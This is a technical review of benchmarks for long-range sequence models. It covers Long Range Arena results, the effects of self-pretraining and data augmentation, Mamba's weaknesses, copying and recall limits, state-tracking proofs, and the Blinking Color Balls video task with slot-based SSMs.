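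For inputs of 16,000 tokens or more, including Path-X, Amos and colleagues split the transformers' input into blocks of 4,096 tokens and let each block attend only to itself and its neighbours, instead of using full attention. A block of Path-X covers 32 rows of the drawing, and information needs three layers to travel from the first block to the last. The result still shows that an attention-based model can learn the task, but not that every token needs direct access to every other.

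### How much of S4's design the training can replace

Amos and colleagues also tested how much S4's specially designed starting values matter. They compared S4 with a much simpler linear recurrent model, each with random and with designed starting values, and averaged the scores across ListOps, Text, Image and Path-X.

| Model | From scratch | Self-pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| S4, designed start | 82.9 | 84.5 |
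| S4, random start | 74.3 | 82.8 |
| Simple linear model, designed start | 77.3 | 83.4 |
| Simple linear model, random start | 55.0 | 80.5 |

The four versions' scores span 28 points when trained from scratch, but only four after self-pretraining. The designed initialization gives S4 an inductive bias, a tendency to learn some patterns easily before it has seen much data. Pretraining can supply most of the same advantage from the data. On reviews, the pretrained filters concentrated on nearer tokens than the designed filters do. On Path-X, they had peaks 128 tokens apart, the length of one image row, so the model had learned how the image was flattened.

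S4 still has an advantage on raw audio and at small model sizes. On recordings of single spoken words, each 16,000 samples long, the self-pretrained transformer scored 91.5% and S4 scored 96.5%. On the Image task, where both models were self-pretrained, the transformer scored 74.4% and S4 scored 83.5% with about 100,000 parameters, but the gap narrowed to about two points at 10 million parameters.

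### More varied data and better position signals

Miralles-González and colleagues then reached similar scores without a separate pretraining stage. They made the training data more varied instead, in a different way for each type of input:

- On the Image task, they altered the training pictures, a standard technique called data augmentation.
- On Pathfinder, they added the easy and intermediate drawings that come with the Arena but that researchers usually leave out.
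- On ListOps, they shuffled the arguments of each operation, which never changes the answer.
- On the two text tasks, they hid 30% of the bytes and trained the model to restore them while it learned the labels.

The transformer averaged 85.69% on the five tasks other than Path-X, and the self-pretrained transformer averaged 84.86% on the same tasks. Path-X was left out because there was not enough computing power to run it.

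They also tested how much the transformer's scores depend on how each token's position is encoded. Attention alone doesn't account for token order, so a transformer needs a position signal. One method learns a separate vector for each position and adds it to the token's vector. Another adds values from fixed waves of different lengths. Rotary encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle proportional to position, so the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them.

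| Position signal | Varied training | Image | Pathfinder | ListOps | Text | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | yes | 67.9 | 90.5 | 41.3 | 64.5 | 69.5 |
| Fixed waves | yes | 85.5 | 92.8 | 47.6 | 88.5 | 80.3 |
| Rotary | yes | 88.2 | 96.3 | 62.9 | 90.3 | 85.7 |
| Rotary | no | 58.8 | 67.1 | 43.9 | 69.7 | 65.0 |

Neither rotary encoding nor more varied training is enough alone. With learned positions, the transformer stays at 64.5% on reviews however varied the training is, probably because it must learn separately at each of thousands of positions that neighbouring bytes form words. With rotary encoding and ordinary training, it averages 65.0%. The comparable average for Amos and colleagues' transformer, trained from scratch with the same type of encoding, is 72.2%. The two groups used different model sizes and settings, and the gap of about seven points is a useful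 measure of how much such choices can affect scores.

MEGA's score fell from 86.25% to 85.15% with the varied training, perhaps because the researchers didn't reproduce its original training exactly. The scores of S4 and S5 barely changed. All three models seem to have been near their best scores already, because their design suits these tasks.

In the last of these experiments, Miralles-González and colleagues trained gMLP, a network whose filters can take any shape. An earlier analysis of SSMs had proposed that a long filter works well if it has far fewer parameters than the sequence has tokens and if its weights shrink with distance. gMLP's filters meet neither condition. With the same varied training, gMLP averaged 85.98%, compared with 84.19% for S4 and 84.61% for S5. The restrictions in SSMs therefore aren't necessary for a high score, and Miralles-González and colleagues conclude that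 they only made learning more efficient on these particular tasks. They report no score for gMLP without the varied training, so their results don't show how much the restrictions improve efficiency.

### Building locality into attention

If SSMs do well because they favour nearby tokens, a transformer should improve when given the same preference. Zimerman and Wolf made two changes to attention, neither of which adds trainable parameters. The first multiplies the score between two tokens by a factor that falls exponentially with the distance between them. This pulls the scores of distant tokens towards zero before the layer turns them into weights, so the layer treats distant tokens almost alike rather than ignoring them. The rate of decay differs between attention heads, and one head has no decay. The second change smooths the weights by averaging each with its neighbours.

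With both changes, the transformer averaged 73.99% on the five tasks without Path-X, twelve points above the best earlier transformer in their comparison. They tested the changes separately on four tasks, with attention limited to blocks of 128 tokens:

| Change to attention | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|
| Penalty proportional to distance (an existing method, ALiBi) | 56.5 |
| Exponential decay | 63.2 |
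| Smoothing | 66.0 |
| Exponential decay and smoothing | 68.5 |

How a model favours nearby tokens evidently matters, since ALiBi also favours them and did much worse. Smoothing alone helped more than decay alone. Smoothing suits images because adjacent pixels are usually similar, and this advantage has little to do with distance.

Zimerman and Wolf explain that a preference for nearby tokens can improve a score for long-range ability because a model can build distant relations from local ones, layer by layer, much as a reader combines letters into words and words into sentences. The results with small convolutions suggest another explanation for part of the gain, which is that the tasks reward local patterns. The two explanations lead to different predictions for Pathfinder, where local patterns are not enough. The full version with both changes scored 81.6% on Pathfinder, ten points above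 the 2020 transformer, so the preference for nearby tokens does seem to help with more than local cues.

They also argue that transformers fail on the Arena because they generalise badly, not because they can't represent the solution. Large transformers reached almost 100% when the training data included the validation examples, and accuracy on new examples rose as the training sets grew. The near-perfect fit alone is weak evidence that transformers can represent the solution, since a model can memorise answers without learning the rule. But they also prove that a single attention layer can reproduce any SSM layer if it has one attention module for each of the SSM's channels, the separate streams of numbers it processes in parallel. A large enough transformer can therefore do whatever S4 can, though the proof doesn't show that training will find the solution.

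### Mamba: strong on language, weak on the Arena

A Transformer's low score on the Arena can hide its ability. Mamba also does badly on the Arena, even though it performs strongly on language and belongs to the family of models that does best on the Arena. Unlike S4, Mamba varies how much of its state it keeps depending on the token, as with the factor αₜ described earlier. In *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing*, Yu and Erichson (2025) compared Mamba with S4D, a simplified S4, and with other SSMs.

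| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Path-X | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 60.5 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 88.2 | 93.1 | 92.0 | 84.9 |
| Mamba | 38.0 | 83.0 | 72.1 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 67.3 | 66.6 |
| S7 (also forgets according to the input) | 63.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 | 61.1 | 65.6 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Block-Biased Mamba | 63.9 | 88.3 | 91.4 | 88.8 | 95.9 | 97.9 | 87.7 |

One of three proposed reasons for Mamba's scores is that its channels share many of their components, so adding channels increases its capacity less than in S4D. When S4D was made to share components in the same way, its accuracy on greyscale images fell from about 88% to below 80%.

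A single token with large values can also make Mamba discard nearly everything it read before. In an experiment demonstrating this, small models read a number, then zeros, then random values, and had to output the size of the first number. S4D handled every case, but the Mamba layer failed when the first number was small and the last values were large.

Letting the content decide what to keep makes sense for a sentence, where a few words carry most of the meaning, but in a flattened photograph there is little reason for one shade of grey to erase what came before. S7's scores fit this account well, since it matches or beats S4D on the three tasks made of symbols and text but falls about 27 to 30 points behind on the three made of pixels. The account does not explain Mamba's poor results on ListOps and Retrieval.

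The third reason is unstable training. A model's accuracy sometimes fell from high to chance level after a single training step. According to their analysis, Mamba's output is more sensitive than S4D's to the settings that control forgetting, and the difference grows roughly with the square root of the sequence length.

The repaired model divides the channels into blocks and computes what to forget separately for each one. It adds a term for each channel that doesn't depend on the input, and it learns the forgetting settings more slowly. It also uses complex numbers, whose powers rotate as well as shrink, so the weight on past tokens can rise and fall with distance. On greyscale images, the full model with eight blocks scored 87.2%, compared with 81.5% without the added term and 53.8% with real numbers. Complex numbers made the largest difference in this test, although the model is named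 after the blocks and the added term. This may be partly because a filter that rises and falls can line up with the rows of a flattened image.

Yu and Erichson also trained the repaired model on a sample of general text, where it predicted about as well as Mamba, so its 21-point gain on the Arena made no visible difference to language modelling. The test was preliminary, but it agrees with the results for S4, which had a large lead on the Arena but no advantage on Wikipedia text. People choosing an architecture for language can learn little from its average Arena score.

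### Pathfinder, and advice for a redesign

Pathfinder is the best reason to keep part of the benchmark. Convolutions that nearly matched MEGA on text scored at chance on Pathfinder until they spanned almost six rows of the drawing, and even then they scored 24 points below MEGA. Block-limited attention also failed. The convolutions probably didn't fail for lack of examples, because their training schedule has the same number of passes that the researchers used when they added the easy and intermediate drawings. The averaging step can't help a local model here either, because short stretches of a path look the same in both kinds of drawing.

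Even so, a low score on Pathfinder may reflect the training data rather than a limit on the model's memory. The same rotary transformer scored 67% when trained only on the hardest drawings and 96% when trained on easier ones as well. Miralles-González and colleagues suggest that the model finds the pattern sooner in easy drawings, and note that it needs several passes over the hardest ones. Researchers who report a Pathfinder score should therefore say which drawings the model trained on.

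The differences between models trained from scratch are worth measuring in their own right. S4 and MEGA reach high scores with few examples and no special training, which is useful to someone who has a few thousand labelled recordings and can't afford more. Even S4's efficiency has limits, since self-pretraining improved its scores by up to 30% when Amos and colleagues cut the training sets to as little as 0.5% of their original size. But a single Arena score combines efficiency with the ability to relate distant tokens, and efficiency has often been mistaken for that ability.

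Miralles-González and colleagues do not design a new benchmark, but they offer some guidelines for one. They recommend synthetic tasks like Pathfinder, in which the designer can control the range that a solution requires. They advise against natural language, because texts that require distant relations and take little compute to train on are hard to find, and suggest simplified artificial languages instead. They also recommend standard methods against overfitting, so that researchers can measure data efficiency separately from long-range ability. One way is to publish two scores for each model, one from plain training and one after self-pretraining or training on varied data. The 2020 transformer and S4 would differ greatly on the first score but only slightly on the second, which would show that most of the gap came from differences in learning.

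## Copying, recall and state tracking: tasks that expose a limit of the architecture

An Arena score can reflect a model's training as much as its architecture. Some simpler tasks allow firmer conclusions about the architecture, because researchers can work out beforehand how much a model must store or what kind of state update it needs. The best studied are copying a random string, looking up a value by its key, and tracking objects that change places.

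### Copying and the size of the state

In the copying task, a model reads a random string followed by a marker, then must output the string. A recurrent model's output depends only on its state after reading the marker. A state of b bits can take at most 2ᵇ values, so the model can produce at most 2ᵇ different outputs. If there are more possible strings than that, some of them lead to the same state, and the model can copy at most one of those correctly.

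An alphabet of D symbols gives Dᴸ strings of length L. The chance of copying a random one correctly is therefore at most

2ᵇ / Dᴸ

Jelassi and colleagues prove this for any model with a fixed-size state, regardless of how many parameters it has or how much it computes at each step. For example, a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers holds 32,000 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so the state can store about 2,050 of them. If the sequence is one token longer, the model can copy it correctly in at most about one in 42,000 attempts.

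The bound doesn't apply to a transformer because its memory grows with the input. Jelassi and colleagues describe a two-layer transformer that copies by matching. It finds the last n tokens it has written in the input and outputs the token that follows them there. This works unless the same run of n tokens occurs twice in the input. In a random string of length L over an alphabet of D tokens, the probability of such a repeat is below L²/Dⁿ. For 300 random letters and n = 5, that is under 1%.

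They then trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters on random letters, as well as a 40-million-parameter LSTM, the largest they could get to train. On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model, and the LSTM didn't learn the task at all. In another experiment, the models learned to copy up to 50 letters and were then tested on up to 1,000. Mamba's and the LSTM's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters. The transformers' accuracy fell more gradually, and one transformer stayed nearly perfect up to 1,000 letters. Some of its attention heads attended only to the last few tokens, and others attended to everything without position signals.

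The counting argument can't explain these failures. Three hundred letters carry about 1,410 bits, which fit into 45 numbers of 32 bits, and a Mamba model of this size has a far larger state. The model had enough capacity to store the strings but didn't learn to use it well enough.

Two lookup tasks show that the amount a model must store still affects its performance. In one, the model reads a string and then a short key taken from it, and must output the tokens that followed the key. In the other, the key comes before the string. The recurrent models, trained on strings of up to 30 tokens, did poorly on longer strings when the key came last but generalised perfectly when it came first. A model that knows the key in advance can ignore everything until the match and then keep a few tokens. Changing the order therefore changes how much the model must remember without changing the string or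 the answer.

Jelassi and colleagues found the same weakness in pretrained models. Given a phone book of 70 or more entries in the prompt, a transformer with 410 million parameters retrieved the requested number more often than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Ordinary text takes less room to store than random letters because much of it is predictable, and shuffling the words makes it less so. When the models had to repeat passages from the web, shuffling hurt Mamba much more than the transformers, and the largest Mamba model copied no shuffled passage of 300 tokens correctly.

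### Associative recall

In associative recall, a model reads key-value pairs, then a single key, and must give the matching value. After "A 4, B 7, C 2, D 9", the query B should produce 7. In early versions, each input had one query at a fixed position, and the vocabulary had fewer than 50 tokens. Gated convolutions, which combine tokens through long learned filters and multiply the results by a transformed copy of the input, solved these versions perfectly.

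Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 language models and found that transformers predicted real text better than gated convolutions. On average, 82% of the gap came from tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the same text, such as a surname that follows the second mention of a first name, though only 6.4% of all tokens were of this kind. A transformer with 70 million parameters predicted these tokens better than a gated convolution with 1.4 billion.

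Arora and colleagues therefore proposed multi-query associative recall, in which the model answers several queries per input, at varying positions and with a vocabulary larger than the model's width. The varying positions expose a weakness in gated convolutions, because their filters combine tokens at the same distances in every input, while the distance from a query to its pair varies. They show that these models must get wider as the input gets longer, whereas attention can solve the task at a width that doesn't depend on length. *Memory by Design* (2026) uses a version with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, in which the hardest inputs have 64 pairs in 256 tokens.

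SSMs such as Mamba adapt what they store to the input, but they face another problem. To store a pair, many of these models multiply a key vector by a value vector and add the resulting grid of numbers to the state. If nothing fades, reading the state with a query q gives

Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · q)

where kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of pair i. The pair whose key matches q contributes the right value. Every other pair adds its own value in proportion to how much its key overlaps with q. At most N vectors can be perpendicular to one another in N dimensions, so once the pairs outnumber the dimensions of the keys, some interference is unavoidable. Attention keeps the pairs apart and can give nearly all its weight to the best match. For Mamba, *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) concludes that the size of the state and the size of the token vectors must both grow with the vocabulary.

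Mamba's recall depends more on the number of pairs than on the length of the input. *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba* (You, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 130-million-parameter model could retrieve a single pair from up to 60,000 tokens, but that its accuracy on 4,000-token inputs fell sharply as the number of pairs grew. A designer who wants to measure memory should therefore add pairs while keeping the input length constant. The test in *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences* (2026) has one pair for every four tokens and goes from 512 tokens to 4,096. That makes it demanding, but the number of pairs grows with the length, so a drop in accuracy could come from the extra pairs or the extra distance.

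### Mamba's local pattern shortcuts

The standard recall task puts all the pairs at the start of the input. You and colleagues trained Mamba on three layouts and tested each model on all of them:

| Position of pairs in training | Tested with pairs at the start | At the end | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99.7% | 15.4% | 22.4% |
| End | 82.6% | 99.4% | 54.1% |
| Scattered | 90.8% | 78.1% | 81.0% |

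The model trained on the standard layout had learned where the pairs usually appear as well as how to look up a value. When You and colleagues gave the same key several different values, this model mostly answered with one from the first quarter of the input. A transformer of similar size, also trained only with pairs at the start, scored about 94% on both other layouts.

They also enlarged Mamba's state to test how much of the problem was memory. For a model trained and tested on scattered pairs, quadrupling the state raised accuracy from 81% to 97%, so memory was a large part of the difficulty there. For the model trained with pairs at the start and tested with pairs at the end, doubling the state raised accuracy from 15% to 40%, but quadrupling it gave only 36%, so extra memory did not correct the model's reliance on where the pairs appeared in training.

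The hardest task tested uses scattered key-value pairs, with four-token keys and eight-token values. Mamba scored below 5% on it, even with the largest state. With an added long filter that lets distant tokens influence what it keeps in its state, Mamba scored 80.5%.

You et al. report a second shortcut, based on answer length. A model trained on one-token values scored 0% on two-token values. This is weaker evidence, because that training included no answers longer than one token.

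### Swaps of five objects

State tracking needs very little memory but a particular kind of update. Suppose five balls lie in a row and a list of swaps follows:

| Step | Order of the balls |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Swap positions 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| Swap positions 2 and 4 | C D E B A |

Ball A ends up in position 5. Five balls have only 120 possible orders, so seven bits are enough to store the current order, however long the list of swaps is. A simple recurrent network can keep this order in its state and update it after each swap.

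Tracking a sequence of swaps without going through them one by one is harder than computing parity. For parity, a model can count all the 1s at once because their order doesn't matter, but the order of swaps does. With up to four objects, the problem still breaks into a fixed number of stages that each require only this kind of counting. Mathematicians call systems that break down this way solvable, and the swaps of five or more objects don't form a solvable system.

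*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) used this fact to prove a limit on S4 and Mamba that Merrill and Sabharwal had earlier proved for transformers. A circuit with a fixed number of stages can reproduce whatever such a model computes. The circuit's gates can check whether at least a given number of their inputs are 1, and its size grows only polynomially with the length of the input. The problems such circuits can solve make up the class TC⁰. Tracking five objects is among the hardest problems in the class NC¹, where the number of stages may grow with the logarithm of the length. If the two classes differ, no S4 or Mamba model can track five objects through every list of swaps, however long.

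The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The number of layers stays fixed as the input gets longer.
- The number of bits per stored number grows no faster than the logarithm of the length.
- TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which is a widely held conjecture.
- The state update is the same at every step, as in S4, or diagonal, as in Mamba. A diagonal update multiplies each number in the state separately.

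The difficulty comes from the last assumption. Multiplying numbers gives the same product in any order, so a product of diagonal updates can't record the order of the swaps. The result concerns lists of unlimited length, so a model with enough layers may still handle every list of up to 20 swaps.

Merrill and colleagues also trained models on three systems with 60 elements each, which kept the vocabulary the same size. One was addition modulo 60, where order doesn't matter. The second was a solvable system where order matters. The third consisted of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. The models received the correct running result at every step during training, and the researchers recorded how many layers each needed to exceed 90% accuracy.

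A simple recurrent network solved all three systems with one layer at every length tested. On the two systems in which order matters, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. This growth fits the theorem for five objects, but the theorem doesn't predict it for the solvable system. Merrill and colleagues suggest that these models may be unable to express a solution there either, or that training may fail to find one. The experiment therefore confirms that the models have difficulty when order matters, but it doesn't show that the proven limit is the cause.

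But SSMs and transformers don't have the same limits. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) proves that SSMs easily handle the flip-flop task, which transformers are known to fail. In this task, a model must report the last value written to a memory cell and ignore everything since.

### Recurrent designs that escape the limit

Merrill and colleagues describe two changes to the SSM that overcome this limit. The first applies a nonlinear function to the state at every step, which turns the SSM into an ordinary recurrent network that can track five objects but is hard to train in parallel. The second updates the state with a full matrix that depends on the current token. A swap can then be a matrix that exchanges two entries of the state, and a product of such matrices depends on their order. The update is still linear, so training remains parallel. Their version of S4 with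 the second change learned the five-object task with one layer.

Full matrices are expensive, so later designs restrict them. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) uses matrices that are mostly zeros. DeltaNet, a widely used linear recurrent model, uses

A = I − β k kᵀ

where I is the matrix that changes nothing and k is a vector of length 1 computed from the token. If k points along the difference between positions 1 and 3, and β is 2, this matrix swaps those two positions exactly. If β stays below 1, as in the formula that Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models*, give for DeltaNet, the matrix can only shrink the difference between the two entries and can't reverse it. A non-diagonal update is therefore not enough by itself. DeltaProduct multiplies several such matrices for each token. Four are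 enough for any rearrangement of five objects, provided β can reach 2, but using four roughly halves the model's speed.

Another approach lets the number of processing rounds grow slowly with the input. In Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, a model merges neighbouring tokens in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and continues until one vector is left. It uses the same weights in every round, and 500 tokens take nine rounds. Pert and colleagues trained it on sequences of 1 to 40 tokens and tested it on 41 to 500. It scored 100% on 18 of 21 tasks, and four of them show how other models compare:

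| Task | Simple recurrent | LSTM | Gated DeltaNet | Transformer (better of two) | Log-depth unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100 | 100 | 53.4 | 49.9 | 100 |
| Position after moves around a ring | 100 | 60.3 | 25.8 | 23.3 | 100 |
| Remember the first symbol | 61.4 | 100 | 30.1 | 79.5 | 100 |
| Remember the first four symbols | 85.0 | 97.3 | 69.4 | 58.2 | 100 |

The simple recurrent network tracked the position on the ring perfectly but often lost the first symbol, while the LSTM did the opposite. Updating a state and preserving one are separate abilities, and a test that combines them can't show which one a model lacks. On ListOps, the log-depth unit's accuracy also fell on expressions longer than those in training, and two earlier tree-shaped models scored higher.

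### How much data state tracking takes

A model that can express a solution may still need an impractical number of examples to learn it. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured the smallest training set from which a model learns to add numbers modulo m. They counted a set as large enough if at least one of 15 training runs succeeded, and did more than 200,000 runs in all. The test sequences had the same range of lengths as the training sequences, so the models didn't have to extrapolate to longer ones.

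The models trained on the final answer alone, on all the running totals listed after the input, or on a running total given beside each token. For parity on lists of up to 20 bits, they needed this many examples:

| Model | Final answer only | Running totals after the input | Running total beside each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 6 layers | not learned | 744 | 2,000 |
| LSTM, 1 layer | 64 | 13,400 | 2 |
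| SSM with full matrices, 1 layer | 38 | not learned | 2 |

The transformer failed when trained on final answers only, even though its training set could include nearly all of the roughly two million possible lists. Merrill and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain this failure, because parity is in TC⁰.

Listing the totals afterwards helps the transformer, which can look back at each total it has written and add the next bit. It hurts the recurrent models, because they must recall the list from the start after reading all of it. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the recurrent models' poor results to limited recall, so in this format the task partly tests memory rather than state tracking.

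They also measured whether learning one length helps with another. For addition modulo 5 on sequences of up to ten numbers, they trained a separate model for each length, then divided the total number of examples these models needed by the number a single model needed to learn all the lengths. The result was 0.28 for the transformer with running totals listed afterwards, so the single model needed about 3.6 times as many examples as the separate models combined. For the LSTM and the SSM with full matrices, the ratio was well above 1 in the other two formats. Mamba's ratio was much closer to the transformer's. The pattern was the same for rearrangements of five objects, and models with a high ratio were also the ones that worked on sequences longer than those in training.

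### Four causes of failure

These experiments suggest a way to diagnose a low score:

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little memory | the number of items to store, or the size of the state, at constant input length | accuracy falls with more items and recovers with a larger state |
| Too little expressive power | the number of layers or the kind of update, on a task that needs few bits | the layers needed keep growing with length, while another kind of update needs only one |
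| Training that doesn't find the solution | the learning rate, random start, examples or supervision, with the architecture unchanged | some settings succeed |
| Hardware that can't run the model | the input length, or the implementation | the model runs normally on shorter inputs |

A training problem can easily look like a lack of memory. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) repeated the multi-query experiments of Arora and colleagues with more finely spaced learning rates. The recurrent models generally improved, and Mamba solved the task on sequences much longer than the model's width. Attention showed a different kind of limit. With one layer, it failed at every width, whereas one-layer recurrent models improved as they became wider. Two layers of attention always solved the task. A natural explanation is that attention needs one layer to link each value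 to its key and another to find the key.

Attention models can also fail because of their training settings. In *Your Query Is My Key* (2026), one attention design scored 3.9% on a recall task and another scored 93.7%. With a lower learning rate and twice as many steps, every design of the same width scored above 92%. Some wider models remained unstable, and one averaged 43.7% over three random starts, with a standard deviation of 42 points. Such an average combines successes and failures, so researchers should report each run.

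One success is enough to show that an architecture can do a task. Only a proof can rule out success in general, because repeated failures, such as transformers' early failures on Path-X, always leave some settings untried. The copying bound is the strongest of the proofs here because it doesn't depend on any conjecture.

Hardware failures should have no score. When Gu and colleagues entered 50% for transformers on Path-X, a model that ran out of memory looked the same as one that ran and guessed. An implementation that gives the same outputs with less memory, such as a version of attention that avoids storing the full table of comparisons between tokens, can sometimes show whether the model does better than guessing.

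### SelectivBench and CogScale

Two suites from 2026 combine tasks of these kinds. Bouhadjar and colleagues consider multi-query recall too simple, and offer SelectivBench instead. Its sequences follow an artificial grammar in which one visible symbol can stand for several hidden states, and the model must work out the hidden state from context. They then add gaps of random noise, or gaps filled with ordinary symbols that break the grammar. These are the accuracies of the largest models, with about 67 to 90 million parameters:

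| Model | No gaps | Noise gaps | Ungrammatical gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 50% | 41% | 35% |
| Gated linear attention | 75% | 68% | 50% |
| Mamba | 89% | 71% | 63% |
| Mamba-2 | 92% | 67% | 64% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 87% | 76% | 57% |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 87% | 74% | 61% |
| Transformer | 86% | 77% | 67% |

Bouhadjar and colleagues attribute DeltaNet's low scores to its inability to clear its state quickly, which the gated versions can do. The transformer's lead on ungrammatical gaps is uncertain because its accuracy there had a standard deviation of seven points over four runs.

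In the last task, models are trained on noise gaps of up to 10 tokens and tested on gaps of up to 100. The transformer's performance falls almost to chance, while Gated DeltaNet and Gated DeltaProduct hold up best. The transformer probably fails because its training data contained no gaps that long. Lack of memory can't be the reason, because it still stores every token.

Bendi-Ouis, de Coudenhove and Hinaut (2026) provide 14 small tasks in *CogScale*, including copying, recall, sorting and the adding problem. They compare seven architectures with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 parameters, using five learning rates and ten random starts for each setting, and recommend the suite as a check before large-scale training. Transformers reached zero error on copying and the adding problem. The best LSTM had 57% error on copying at the easier level and 84% at the harder one.

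The harder level has longer sequences, longer delays, a larger vocabulary and more training examples, so a change in score between levels can't be attributed to any one of these. Comparing model sizes is more informative. On the easier adding problem, a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, had an average error of 36% with 10,000 parameters and 55% with 100,000. A larger network of the same kind shouldn't have less memory, so the higher error is more likely due to training.

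Researchers can also use the suite to study memory directly. *Dynamical Memory Transformer* (2026) tests a model with a separate set of recurrent memory units on five of the tasks. Configurations with more and larger memory units scored substantially better on copying and on continuing a repeated sequence.

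## Blinking Color Balls: a multi-object video task

In most tests of recall and state tracking, the model receives clean symbols, such as letters, key-value pairs or lists of swaps. Blinking Color Balls tests similar abilities in video, where the model also has to work out from pixels which object is which. Jiang, Deng and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with a new kind of SSM. They argued that existing long-range tests, including the Long Range Arena, typically involve a single object and a single pattern, while real videos contain several things that move and change separately. "Single object" is a loose description of ListOps, which has nested lists, or of Pathfinder, which has several paths. But nothing in the Arena moves, so none of its tasks tests whether a model can keep a history for each of several moving objects.

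### The two colouring rules

Each video shows balls bouncing around an empty window. The model receives the first 5 or 10 frames, called the context, and must generate the next one, the target. In every context frame, the generator gives one randomly chosen ball one of five colours, also chosen at random, and makes the rest white. The choices are independent across frames, so a ball may be coloured several times, in the same colour or different ones, or never.

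The colours in the target follow one of two rules. Under Earliest Color, each ball takes the first non-white colour it had. Under Most Frequent Color, it takes the one it had most often, or the earliest of them if several are tied. A ball that never lit up stays white under both rules. Here is an example with three balls and five context frames:

| Frame | Ball A | Ball B | Ball C |
|---|---|---|---|
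| 1 | red | white | white |
| 2 | white | blue | white |
| 3 | green | white | white |
| 4 | white | yellow | white |
| 5 | green | white | white |
| Target, Earliest Color | red | blue | white |
| Target, Most Frequent Color | green | blue | white |

Ball A was red first but green more often, so the two rules give it different colours. Ball B was blue once and yellow once, and the tie goes to blue because blue came first.

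The balls in the videos are all white except the one that is lit, and they have no letters on them, so a model has to follow each ball from frame to frame to know that the one now near the left wall was red at the start. The task therefore requires both remembering colours and tracking positions.

The evidence for Earliest Color is mostly near the start of the input. The colour in frame 1 always decides one ball's answer, because no frame comes before it. With m balls, the colour in frame j matters only if the ball that lights up in that frame has not lit up before. The probability of this is (1 − 1/m)^(j−1), which with five balls falls to 13% by frame 10.

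### Ten images, 2,560 patches

Jiang, Deng and colleagues lengthen the input by cutting each context frame into patches and feeding them to the model one at a time:

| Patches per frame | 5 context frames | 10 context frames |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 80 | 160 |
| 8×8 | 320 | 640 |
| 16×16 | 1,280 | 2,560 |

They call the longest input "2560 frames", but it consists of 2,560 patches from 10 images, with 10 colour events. Taken literally, the phrase would mean a video of a minute or more, depending on the frame rate.

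Ten events take little room to store. Each event is one of 5m combinations of ball and colour, where m is the number of balls, so N frames carry N·log₂(5m) bits of colour information. With five balls and ten frames, that is about 46 bits, compared with about 1,410 for the 300 random letters that Jelassi and colleagues had their models copy. The model also needs the positions of the balls, but it can overwrite those as the video proceeds. If a model fails on this task, the cause is probably difficulty recognising the balls, tracking them or learning to preserve the colours, rather than the size of its state.

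The hyperparameter table lists the two largest sequence lengths as 1,024 and 2,048 instead of 1,280 and 2,560. With 256 patches per frame, those lengths would mean four and eight context frames, which appear nowhere else in the paper. The charts and the length formula both support 1,280 and 2,560, so the table is probably wrong or left over from an earlier version.

### Slots

A slot-based model divides its memory into several vectors, called slots, each of which can come to represent one object. The slot SSM that Jiang, Deng and colleagues proposed has six slots and processes each patch in three steps:

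1. A small transformer reads the patch and produces a separate input vector for each slot.
2. Each slot updates its own state from its own input vector. The update is the one Mamba uses, with the same weights for every slot.
3. The six slots exchange information through attention.

For slot k, the second step is

hₜᵏ = A(sₜᵏ) hₜ₋₁ᵏ + B(sₜᵏ) sₜᵏ

where sₜᵏ is the slot's input vector and hₜᵏ is its state. Mamba's update is diagonal to begin with, so the numbers in its state never mix directly. What the slots change is the control over forgetting. In a single-state model, the whole input vector determines how much each part of the state keeps, so one ball lighting up can affect what the model retains about the others. In the slot SSM, the input to one slot determines only what that slot keeps.

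After the last patch, a decoder draws the whole target image from the six slots. Jiang, Deng and colleagues looked at which slot the decoder relied on for each part of the image and found that each slot tended to specialise in one object or one coherent part of the scene, even though nothing in the training objective assigns a ball to a slot.

They compared the slot SSM with four other models. All were matched in size except RIM, an earlier recurrent network that is necessarily larger because each of its modules has its own weights.

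| Model | How it stores the past | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slot SSM | six separate states, shared weights | low error at all six lengths |
| Slot transformer | six vectors for every patch | competitive up to 640 patches |
| Slot RNN | six GRU states, mixed after every patch | fairly low error at 80 and 160 patches, much worse beyond 320 |
| Single-state SSM | one state | fairly low error at 80 and 160 patches, much worse beyond 320 |
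| RIM | six modules, of which only some update at each step | failed at every length |

### Reading the results

Jiang, Deng and colleagues measure the mean squared error between the drawn image and the true target image. They plot the errors on charts with an axis from 0 to 0.06 but don't print the values, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps.

They mark missing results in the charts as "Out-of-Memory" or "Not converged". They write that the other models could not run at 1,280 and 2,560 patches. But each of the two five-frame charts has only three such marks for four competing models, so at least one competitor seems to have produced a result at 1,280.

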